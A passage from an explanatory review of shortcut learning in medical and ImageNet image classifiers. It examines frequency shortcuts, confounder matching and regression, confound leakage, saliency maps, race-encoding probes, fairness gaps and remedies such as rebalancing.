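However, the network had never seen filtered images, and it also labelled 12% of the other photographs as zebras after the same filtering. A network trained on photographs with altered textures still recognised 98% of Siamese cats after filtering, but it also labelled 55% of the other photographs as Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues see these false alarms as a further sign of a shortcut, but the filter could also be making any picture look a little like a Siamese cat to the network.

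*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) used a faster search to study all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The search tested random combinations of frequencies and gradually narrowed them down to about 5% of the spectrum. With only those frequencies, ResNet18 could still recognise 22 categories more than half the time, the larger ResNet50 could recognise 33, and two transformers could recognise 54 and 142. Each network recognised only one to three categories more than 90% of the time. With about 22% of the frequencies, the networks recognised between 642 and 890 categories more than half the time. The search may have missed some strong shortcuts, but most categories seem to need more of the spectrum.

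"Window screen" was the only category in which ResNet18 recognised more than 90% of the filtered photographs. It recognised 94% of them, compared with 66% of the intact ones. The team concludes that the network relied mainly on these frequencies and failed to learn other features. But keeping a few scattered waves can itself produce a mesh-like pattern, so we would also need to know how many other filtered photographs the network classified as window screens.

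Reliance on these frequencies didn't always hurt. The networks did better on the affected categories than on others when the test photographs were blurred, noisy or newly collected, because the textures mostly survived. They did worse on the affected categories when tested on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The better performance on photographs follows partly from how the affected categories were defined, as those that a network can recognise in badly degraded photographs.

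Deleting the frequencies that a search has found may not remove even a narrow cue. When the team repeated its search on CIFAR-10, different runs selected different frequencies for aeroplanes, and the filtered pictures showed similar stripes at different angles. If one set of stripes can replace another, a network trained without the first could learn the second. Filtering is more likely to work on a cue with a fixed period, such as a grid, than on a texture that many combinations of waves can produce.

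## Does balancing or adjusting for known confounders remove the signal?

Instead of masking or filtering images, researchers can choose patients so that a confounder no longer predicts the label, or estimate the confounder's effect on the image and subtract it. Neither method requires knowing where in the image the signal lies, so both seem well suited to distributed signals. But both require accurate records of the confounder, and subtraction also requires a correct model of how the confounder affects the image.

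### Matching, stratifying and weighting

Suppose hospital A supplies 80 films with pneumonia and 20 without, and hospital B supplies 20 with and 80 without. Stratifying by hospital gives two separate comparisons of 100 films each. Matching within hospitals gives 20 pairs at each and discards the other 120 films. Weighting keeps all the films but counts some more than others. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight as

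P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z),

where Y is the label, Z is the confounder and P(Y,Z) is the share of films with that combination. An ill patient at hospital A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.625, and a healthy one gets 0.5 × 0.5/0.1 = 2.5. Each of the four combinations then counts as 50 films, so the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They replaced the top of each picture with red or blue noise and trained networks to tell low digits from high ones. When the colour usually matched the label, accuracy was 93.7% on similar pictures and 71.7% on pictures where colour and label were unrelated. After they balanced the colour, accuracy was 87.1% and 88.0% respectively, and a probe could no longer recover the colour from the network's last internal layer. They then added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label,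 but balanced only the noise colour. Accuracy was 76.9% on the training distribution and 64.7% on pictures where neither cue was related to the label.

Even when balancing removes differences in known confounders, images can retain much information about their source. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) took brain scans of 592 people, half from each of two British studies, and matched the two halves for age and sex. They removed the skull from each scan, aligned the brains and standardised the brightness. A classifier could still identify which study a scan came from with 97.0% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on how the brains were aligned.

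But these traces didn't help predict sex, because both halves had the same proportion of women. Accuracy for sex was 82.6%, between the 81.4% and 84.5% that the team got within single studies. It rose to 94.6% when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other.

### A fracture detector that stopped working

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, provide the clearest case of balancing eliminating a signal. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Their models predicted all 20 variables they tried from the images alone. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

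The team then tested the fracture model on sets of films chosen in different ways. Each set contained the same 207 films with a fracture and about as many without. To match the two groups, the team calculated how much each pair of patients differed on the recorded variables and, for each film with a fracture, picked the most similar unused film without one. They didn't alter the images or retrain the model.

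| How the team chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last result was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Doctors order different imaging for someone who has just fallen than for someone with an old ache, and the model had apparently learned to recognise such differences. If it had detected fractures, it should still have been able to tell which of the matched patients had one, since only half of them did.

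Matching worked so well because the hospital had recorded the variables the model relied on. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the images did, and adding the images did not improve the prediction. The model also had little real evidence of fracture to use, because the team had shrunk the images to 299 by 299 pixels, passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to ten numbers per image. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers.

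The films still contained the signal, however. Matching had removed its link with fracture in one test set, but the link would return with the hospital's usual mix of patients. Matching the test set also didn't improve the detector.

A hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues built in Australia kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley's team matched its test patients in the same way. The model cropped each film to the hip joint, then processed the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was also trained on about twice as many films, with a higher share of fractures. Badgeley's team had fewer recorded variables to match on, so this test was less strict, but it shows that matching doesn't always ruin a model's performance.

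### Knees, beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18 networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer, a task with no medical basis. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

The films contain information about where, when and how they were taken, though knees don't show what people eat. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier paper on the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. Hill and colleagues linked their networks' success to several such variables, including the X-ray equipment and the centre, and found that a network could also learn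 to predict the year a film was taken.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers' attempts to remove confounding cues were only marginally successful. Brandon Hill explains in the article that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it previously ignored.

A network that perfectly recognises one yes-or-no characteristic can distinguish abstainers from others with an AUC of 0.63 if that characteristic is 26 percentage points more common among abstainers. An AUC of 0.73 requires a gap of 46 points. Several smaller differences, for example in sex, age, weight and region, could add up to the same AUC, and removing one of them would leave the rest.

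For the same reason, the result is less absurd than it sounds. A person who knew only a patient's age, sex and home town could probably also guess better than chance whether the patient drinks beer, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the task as one that should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. It would be a mistake to conclude from the result that drinking beer visibly changes the knee.

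The experiments also don't establish which cues the beer network used. Hill and colleagues point out that learning to recognise a variable "merely establishes potential" for using it in another task (quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

### Reversing a confounder in the test set

In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models use sex and age to predict race. They trained ResNet-34 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients, then varied the mix of sexes in the test set. Each test set had equal numbers of White and non-White patients. At a skew of x%, x% of the White patients were women and x% of the non-White patients were men. So at 0% all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, and at 100% the reverse was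 true. The sexes were balanced at 50%, although the abstract describes confounding as increasing over the whole range. They did the same with age, dividing patients at 40.

When Bachina and colleagues tested the CheXpert network on MIMIC-CXR, its AUC for race fell from about 0.93 with no skew in the test data to about 0.87 with 100% skew by sex and 0.85 with 100% skew by age. (The abstract reports a drop of about 0.07 for every 10% of skew by sex, which must be a slip, since the AUC would then end up near 0.23.) By contrast, a network trained to predict sex had an AUC of about 0.99 whatever the mix of races. Bachina and colleagues conclude that networks may predict race mainly by detecting other features. They also cite ultrasound experiments by Duffy and colleagues, who skewed the training data instead.

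The drop is good evidence that the network's race scores depend partly on sex and age, but it is too small to show that they depend "mainly" on them. A network that relied only on sex would have an AUC as far below 0.5 at one extreme as above 0.5 at the other. In the averaging model, AUCs of 0.93 and 0.87 correspond to d′ values of 2.09 and 1.59. If sex adds to the separation at one extreme and subtracts the same amount at the other, the remaining evidence has a d′ of 1.84, or an AUC of 0.90. Sex alone contributes a d′ of 0.25, or an AUC of 0.57. The results for age give nearly the same split.

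The contrast with sex prediction isn't decisive either. Sex is so easy to recognise in a chest X-ray that using race as a clue would add little to a network's accuracy.

Confounding is a more convincing explanation for ultrasound. Using only recorded illnesses, Duffy and colleagues could distinguish White patients from the others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as their network did from the images. A combination of illnesses could therefore account for all of the network's performance. Sex can't have been the main cue in the original data, because matching the training data for sex lowered the network's AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57.

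### Subtracting the confounder

Regressing out a confounder requires a model of how it affects the image features. For each feature x and confounder z, researchers fit a line, x = a + bz, and keep the difference between x and the line. If z records which of two hospitals an image came from, this subtracts each hospital's average x from the values for its own images. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating a and b on the training data only and applying them to the test data, so that the test stays independent.

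A linear adjustment can miss much of the difference between hospitals. Suppose a pixel has values of 49 and 51 at one hospital and 40 and 60 at another. Both averages are 50, so subtracting them leaves the difference in spread, which a network can still use to identify the hospital.

Regressing out a confounder can also remove real signal. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted the ages of 9,302 people from brain activity. Older people in such studies tend to move more in the scanner, so the team regressed out head movement. The average error was then 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years they got after shuffling the ages. But when they left the scans unadjusted and chose test groups in which age and movement were unrelated, the error was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 for shuffled ages. The scans contained information about age beyond movement, and the regression had removed too much of what age and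 movement shared.

ComBat, a widely used method for data from several sites, adjusts the average and spread of each feature. According to *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), it treats all variation not shared across sites as unwanted. If one site scanned mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, that variation includes the effect of the disease. Researchers often give ComBat the diagnosis so that it preserves this effect, but a clinic doesn't yet know a new patient's diagnosis.

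Image standardisation, which MRI researchers call harmonisation, changes the scans themselves to give them a common appearance. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, compared seven such methods on brain scans from 17 sites. Classifiers trained on the original scans identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. They scored only 0.33 to 0.45 on the outputs of three methods, which many studies would count as success. But new classifiers trained on those outputs scored 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Blurring the scans, which does not harmonise them, lowered the score of another classifier trained on original scans from 0.95 to 0.07. The outline of the head alone identified the site with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, so some of the remaining signal did not depend on brightness.

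Adjusting for the characteristics of the people scanned does not replace adjusting for the scanner. Rahbar (2026) regressed age, sex and diagnosis out of the features of three brain-scan networks in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*. A linear probe's score for recognising the site, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, kept at least 95% of its value.

Removing the directions that linear classifiers used to recognise the site lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.07. The method nearly guarantees such a drop, and it can harm the network's performance on its main task. When Rahbar removed such directions at every depth of a network that outlines brain structures, the overlap between its outlines and the reference fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions lowered the overlap only to 0.83, so the features that identified the site also carried information about anatomy.

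### How an adjustment can add information

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show that regressing out a confounder can write it into the data. Suppose a feature is either present (1) or absent (0). In group A, 50 of 100 people have it, and in group B, 51 of 100 do. The feature is practically useless for telling the groups apart. Regressing out the group means subtracting 0.50 from everyone in A and 0.51 from everyone in B:

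| | Feature absent | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group B | −0.51 | 0.49 |

The averages are now equal, as intended. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a few yes-or-no rules can identify everyone's group perfectly. In a similar simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 1.00. They found this leakage with decision trees, neural networks and other nonlinear methods but not with linear ones.

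This example is the extreme case because the group is both the confounder and the label. Normally the leaked information is about the confounder, and it helps predict the label only to the extent that the two are related. The effect can still be large. The team used 6,016 speech features to classify 126 people as having or not having attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out only depression, which was strongly related to ADHD in this sample, raised the AUC to 0.91.

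An increase could also mean that the adjustment had removed noise and revealed a real signal. To check, the team shuffled each feature among the participants before the adjustment, which destroys any real information about them. The AUC after regressing out depression was still 0.84, so the adjustment itself must have supplied most of the information. The shuffling test can miss leakage, as it did in one of their simulations, so a negative result is less informative than a positive one.

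These speech features were continuous, and the leakage came from their skewed or otherwise irregular distributions. Images are also at risk from rounding, because most image files store grey levels as whole numbers. If a pixel averages 120.3 at one hospital and 121.8 at another, subtracting the hospital's average turns a value of 125 into 4.7 or 3.2. All adjusted values for that pixel have one fractional part at the first hospital and a different one at the second, and the same happens at most other pixels. Subtracting averages could therefore turn a faint difference between hospitals into an exact label spread over the whole image. Rounding the results to whole numbers would remove the fractions, but not the existing differences in spread or texture.

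### What a signal that survives adjustment proves

If a network still predicts the label after a sound adjustment, the recorded confounders, as measured and modelled, don't explain all of its performance. The true confounders still might, because records are imprecise. Suppose illness severity has a correlation of 0.8 with both an image feature and the label, and nothing else links the feature to the label. The feature and label then have a correlation of 0.64, which adjusting for true severity would reduce to zero. If only 70% of the variance in the hospital's severity score reflects true severity, adjusting for the score leaves a correlation of 0.35.

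Adding more patients doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.35 more precise. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) finds that false conclusions of this kind are most common in large samples with moderately reliable measurements, where the error rate can approach 100%. The large X-ray collections, with their crude disease labels, fit that description fairly well.

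Whether a signal survives adjustment also doesn't show whether it is biological or an artefact. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same correlations can arise whether the variable adjusted for is a common cause of the other two or a step between them. If worse access to care leaves Black patients with more advanced disease, and that disease shows on the film, then disease is part of why race is visible. Adjusting for disease would remove that part of the signal along with any confounding.

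For race prediction from X-rays, the recorded variables were much weaker predictors than the images, so even a perfect match on those variables would probably leave most of the signal. But Gichoya and colleagues mostly stratified their test sets by one variable at a time. Burns and colleagues' results from a single model of machine with similar exposure settings are stronger evidence, because they held several technical variables steady at once. For hip fractures, the recorded variables were stronger predictors than the images, and matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. A stricter test would match patients on machine, view, positioning, build, age, sex and severity of illness together, but the public collections mostly lack the necessary records.

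## How can one tell whether a model uses a signal that has no location?

Saliency maps suit localised cues, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. A cue like the brightness of the whole film has no single location to highlight, but the software still produces a map.

If a network simply averages all n pixels, brightening any pixel by one grey level changes the output by 1/n, so a map of derivatives has the same value everywhere. Real networks never weight pixels quite equally, and many programs scale each map's colours so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red. A 1% difference between two regions can then look like a hot spot.

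Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative, adds up the derivatives along a path from a black image to the real one. For the averaging network, this gives a pixel of brightness x the value x/n, so the map is a scaled copy of the X-ray. Bones are among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so they stand out on the map, and a radiologist might well conclude that the network responds specifically to bone when it only measures average brightness.

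Better methods can also mislead in this way, because a map shows which places matter to the network but not which features it uses there. If the map marks the lungs, the network may be using the shadow of a disease or the contrast of the film in that area.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose a shortcut when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They then added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the signal.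 A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal.

They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal, using a similarity score that is about 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with a tag, four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, but still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when it didn't. For the dog photographs, maps of plain derivatives resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it used it (0.71). These methods probably mark sharp edges, including the tag's, to some extent whatever the network does.

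None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV tests whether the model's output depends on a feature that the user defines with example images, and it didn't reliably reveal the blur either, even when the researchers gave it examples of the blur.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, classifiers with a shortcut got a median rating of 4. With explanations but no warning about possible shortcuts, the median was 3. It fell to 2 only among people who had received the warning and used TCAV.

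*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. Neither conclusion applies easily to distributed shortcuts. All the signals that Adebayo's team planted, including the blur, occupied a known area, so the team could draw an ideal map to compare explanations with. No such map exists for a cue that covers the whole image.

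### Comparing the maps of three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents a method called OSCAR, which avoids interpreting any single map. It works as follows:

1. Take the model under test and train two more. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The other does the same task as the model under test, but learns from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label.
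2. Make a saliency map for every test image with each model.
3. Divide the maps into blocks, average each block and rank the blocks by importance.
4. Take each block's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Measure how far the rankings of the tested model and the attribute model agree beyond what the balanced model explains.

The last step is necessary because any two chest X-ray models will probably rank the chest above the black border. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It predicts both rankings from the balanced model's ranking and correlates what is left over. With T for the tested model, A for the attribute model and B for the balanced one, this is equivalent to

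r(T,A | B) = (r_TA − r_TB·r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

For example, if T and A each have a correlation of 0.8 with B and a correlation of 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation given B is zero, because B explains all of the correlation between them. If their correlation with each other is 0.9 instead, the partial correlation is 0.72.

The researchers built strong shortcuts into the training data. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the tested model learned from 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without fluid and men with it. In the training photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. With ResNet50, the partial correlation was about 0.96 on CelebA and 0.91 on CheXpert.

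The team then added exceptions until they made up 40% of the training images. On CheXpert, the partial correlation fell towards zero. On CelebA, it became negative, so the tested model now gave less weight to the regions that the gender model used most. The paper interprets this reversal as a sign of a localised cue, since a model can rely less on the lower face and more on the hair. The lack of a clear reversal on CheXpert suggests a diffuse cue, perhaps partly the shadow of breast tissue.

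The researchers are right to be cautious about this interpretation. Another network, InceptionV3, showed signs of using a more localised cue on the same X-rays, and its correlation did become slightly negative. The maps are also coarse, starting as a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet50, so even a compact cue would look somewhat spread out.

OSCAR could also miss a cue that is spread perfectly evenly across the image. Every block would then matter equally, and chance would largely determine the ranking. The high correlation on CheXpert therefore suggests that the cue for sex is uneven, even if it is widespread. The evidence also remains correlational, because two models that rank the same regions highly may still use different features there.

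A probe would not have detected these shortcuts. On CheXpert, a probe could predict sex from the ResNet50's features with an AUC of 0.924 when the network was trained on the most skewed data and 0.909 when it was trained on balanced data. Yet the network trained on skewed data did far worse on the patients who did not fit the pattern in that data.

### Reading race from a network trained on photographs

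Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little a successful probe can mean. They used the same patients as Gichoya and colleagues and trained probes to predict race from the frozen features of disease networks. They also did this with a network trained only on ImageNet photographs and with one whose parameters were random. These are the AUCs on CheXpert:

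| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random parameters | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to recognise race in them. General-purpose image features are enough for a probe to learn to predict race.

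A network can encode race without using it. Suppose two internal features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race depends on x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover race perfectly by subtracting one feature from the other. But race has no effect on the disease score, because the sum and the difference are independent.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that the disease network used race. The direction along which its features varied most separated healthy from diseased films but hardly separated the racial groups. A network trained to predict disease, sex and race together recognised race much better than the probes did, by about 0.17 in AUC on average, but was no better at detecting disease. However, the disease network's output for fluid around the lungs differed between Black patients and the others. The team found no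 strong evidence that the network used race, but acknowledged that their methods could miss weak links.

This matters for software that searches for shortcuts automatically. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods and looks for information about an attribute in a model's features beyond what the label provides. By that definition, the ImageNet network would probably have a race shortcut before it was trained to diagnose anything. The methods also disagree. In artificial data without a shortcut, three of the 12 methods tested reported one every time. Excluding those three, three to five of the remaining ten methods detected sex in CheXpert, depending on the encoder.

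### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. The models covered every combination of four diagnostic labels, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts. For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and the size of the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the model wrongly cleared ill patients.

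Models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung.

Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that this confirms the use of demographic shortcuts, which is too strong. A correlation of 0.71 means that encoding accounts for about half of the variation in the gap, and a third factor could influence both. For example, the models differed in settings such as the learning rate, and a model that has learned more from its data might encode more of everything and also produce a larger gap. Yang and colleagues themselves note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. In the MIT news article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton writes more cautiously that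 the models "may be using" demographic categories as a shortcut.

The results of Glocker and Yang are compatible, because training for disease may add little information about race on average while some models still encode more of it than others and have larger gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* comes closer to an experiment by training models jointly on the diagnosis and the attribute to vary how strongly they encode the attribute, then measuring whether the gap changes with it.

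One can also remove the attribute from the features. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* did this for 24 patient characteristics, ten findings and six encoders. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the characteristic, trained a new classifier for the finding, and measured how much the AUC fell.

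| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Drop in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of a characteristic's association with a finding among the patients predicted the drop much better than how strongly the encoder encoded it. This is good evidence that linear classifiers on these encoders gain little from race. It is weaker evidence about networks trained end to end, which can also use nonlinear traces of race. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91. The new classifiers may also have compensated with other features, so the drops could understate how much the original classifiers relied on race.

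### Equal rankings and unequal errors

Much of the concern about race shortcuts began with gaps in error rates. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021) found that models trained on MIMIC-CXR more often wrongly declared patients healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Patients in these groups were less often wrongly declared ill. The researchers concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose these patients, since random noise would increase both kinds of error.

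The argument against noise is sound, but any overall shift in a group's scores produces the same pattern. Suppose a model gives healthy patients an average score of 0 and ill patients 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and calls everyone above 1 ill. It then raises false alarms for 16% of healthy patients and misses 16% of ill ones. If every score in one group is 0.4 higher, false alarms in that group rise to 27% and missed cases fall to 8%. The AUC within the group is still 0.92, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order.

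The gaps in false-positive rates that Lotfinia and colleagues found at a shared threshold mostly look like this. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was 12 percentage points, about the same as in the example. Among patients under 40, the median classifier gave false positives on 28% of White patients' films without the finding and 13% of Hispanic patients'. It also detected the finding in 70% of White patients' films that showed it, but only 50% of Hispanic patients'.

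Race gaps in AUC were not significant within either hospital, but 40 of the 117 classifiers had significant gaps when the team pooled the two hospitals' data. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of the apparent race gap was a gap between hospitals.

Finding no significant AUC gaps doesn't prove that the rankings were equally good. In MIMIC-CXR, a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, and the median observed gap was 0.06.

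Equal AUCs don't rule out a shortcut. A network that recognised race almost perfectly and added 0.4 to the disease score of everyone in one group would produce the same result as in the example. A larger share of bedside films in that group could have the same effect without the network using race, and the error rates don't show which is the cause. Separate thresholds for each group would close the gap in either case, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that these are hard to set for small groups and require clear boundaries between races.

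The gap was about as large with an untrained encoder as with the public ones (median 0.093 against 0.092, averaged over the two hospitals). This doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the classifier on top of the encoder was still trained on disease labels, and Glocker's probes could predict race from random features too.

Differences in age and disease rates between groups of patients explain some gaps, but not all. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill Black patients whom the model wrongly labelled "no finding" fell from 25% to 21%, close to the overall target of 20%. But in CheXpert, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients than in White patients (72% against 78%).

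### Changing the input

Tests of whether a model uses a signal differ in how much one needs to know beforehand.

| Test | What one must know first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the suspected trace | What the trace looks like | Misses traces nobody suspects |
| Break or reverse the correlation in the test set | Each patient's value for the confounder | Other characteristics may change too |
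| Generate counterfactual images | Nothing about the cue's appearance, but people must interpret the changes | One edit may change several features |
| Test on data from another source | Nothing | Doesn't identify the cue |

Adebayo and colleagues used a version of the first test on their own networks. They measured the probability that adding the signal to an image makes the model assign it to the class associated with that signal, which they call the spurious score. The test doesn't require the signal to have a location. A researcher who suspects JPEG compression can recompress every test image, and one who suspects contrast can apply one hospital's contrast curve to another hospital's films. If the model gives each image x a score f(x), the effect is the average of f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the altered image.

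A model's output can change for reasons other than a shortcut. A sound diagnostic model should react to local contrast to some extent, and any model may react to unfamiliar images. It therefore helps to test a model trained on balanced data with the same altered images, and to keep the alterations within the range of the training images. Photographing one object with two cameras, or scanning one tissue slide on several machines, produces such variation without artificial editing.

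Race is harder to test in this way because nobody knows how to change only the race-related signal in an X-ray. Researchers can use the generator that Lang and colleagues built to find candidates, such as the position of the collarbones, and then test them one at a time. They can also avoid the problem by breaking the correlation in the test set, which requires patient records but no description of the cue. Badgeley and colleagues used this method to expose their hip-fracture model's reliance on shortcuts.

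External tests require the least knowledge, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR models on data from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on the other data, but the size of a model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR didn't reliably predict its size on the other data. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.98 for age when the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for sex and race combined when the diagnosis was a collapsed lung. It was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute.

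In another of their tests, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and women about equally often when tested on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The model may have relied on a cue that stopped working mainly for women, or the new hospital's X-rays of women may have differed more from the training X-rays than its X-rays of men did.

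## What reduces reliance on distributed signals?

Remedies for shortcut learning differ in what researchers must know beforehand. Some require knowing where the cue is, or at least assuming that it is small. Some require knowing the cue's value for every training image, such as which scanner took the image. Others require a set of images in which the cue is missing or uninformative, and a few require only a general assumption about what shortcuts are like. A cue spread across the whole image mainly rules out the remedies that depend on location.

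### Methods that assume a small cue

The "neural lens" in *Localized Shortcut Removal* finds the cue's location by itself, but Müller and colleagues designed it for small cues. The lens consists of two networks in front of the classifier. One produces a map A of how strongly to change each pixel, and the other produces replacement pixels R, so the classifier receives

I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I,

where I is the original image. The lens learns to lower the classifier's accuracy while the classifier learns to raise it. A penalty sets in once the average of A exceeds a chosen limit, which stops the lens from repainting the whole picture.

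With a limit of 2.5%, the lens worked well against coloured dots planted in CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on photographs without dots rose from 28.5% to 70.5%, compared with 75.1% for a network trained without dots. On the geese and pelicans without a planted cue, the lens lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.9% to 76.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

When the watermark was spread across the whole picture, the team raised the limit to 10%, but accuracy recovered much less. A limit on area is a problem because, in the averaging model, replacing a tenth of the pixels hardly lowers the AUC. To hide a uniform brightness shift, the lens would have to change every pixel, even if only by half a grey level. Penalizing the size of the changes instead of their area would allow this, but it could also let the lens erase faint signs of disease. The team's only test on real X-rays compared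 saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether the lens helps at other hospitals.

### When every image has a label for the cue

Müller and Berens tested remedies that use such labels. They trained networks to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional retinal scans. The cue in this task was distributed, because a filter weakened a narrow band of frequencies across the whole of some scans. The filter's presence matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training data. In a second task, detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis equally often. The hardest test reversed these correlations.

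The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which here meant showing the network the rare combinations more often. Another was to split the network's internal features into a part for the disease, z₁, and a part for the cue, z₂, and to penalise any dependence between them:

loss = classification error + λD(z₁, z₂).

D is the distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the AUCs for the disease when the correlation was reversed:

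| Training | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Split features | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Splitting alone failed on the X-rays, perhaps because its goals of accurate prediction and independent features conflict. Disease and sex had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so features that predict them well will also be correlated. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but a different measure of dependence reached 0.85 without rebalancing, so the conflict can be overcome in other ways.

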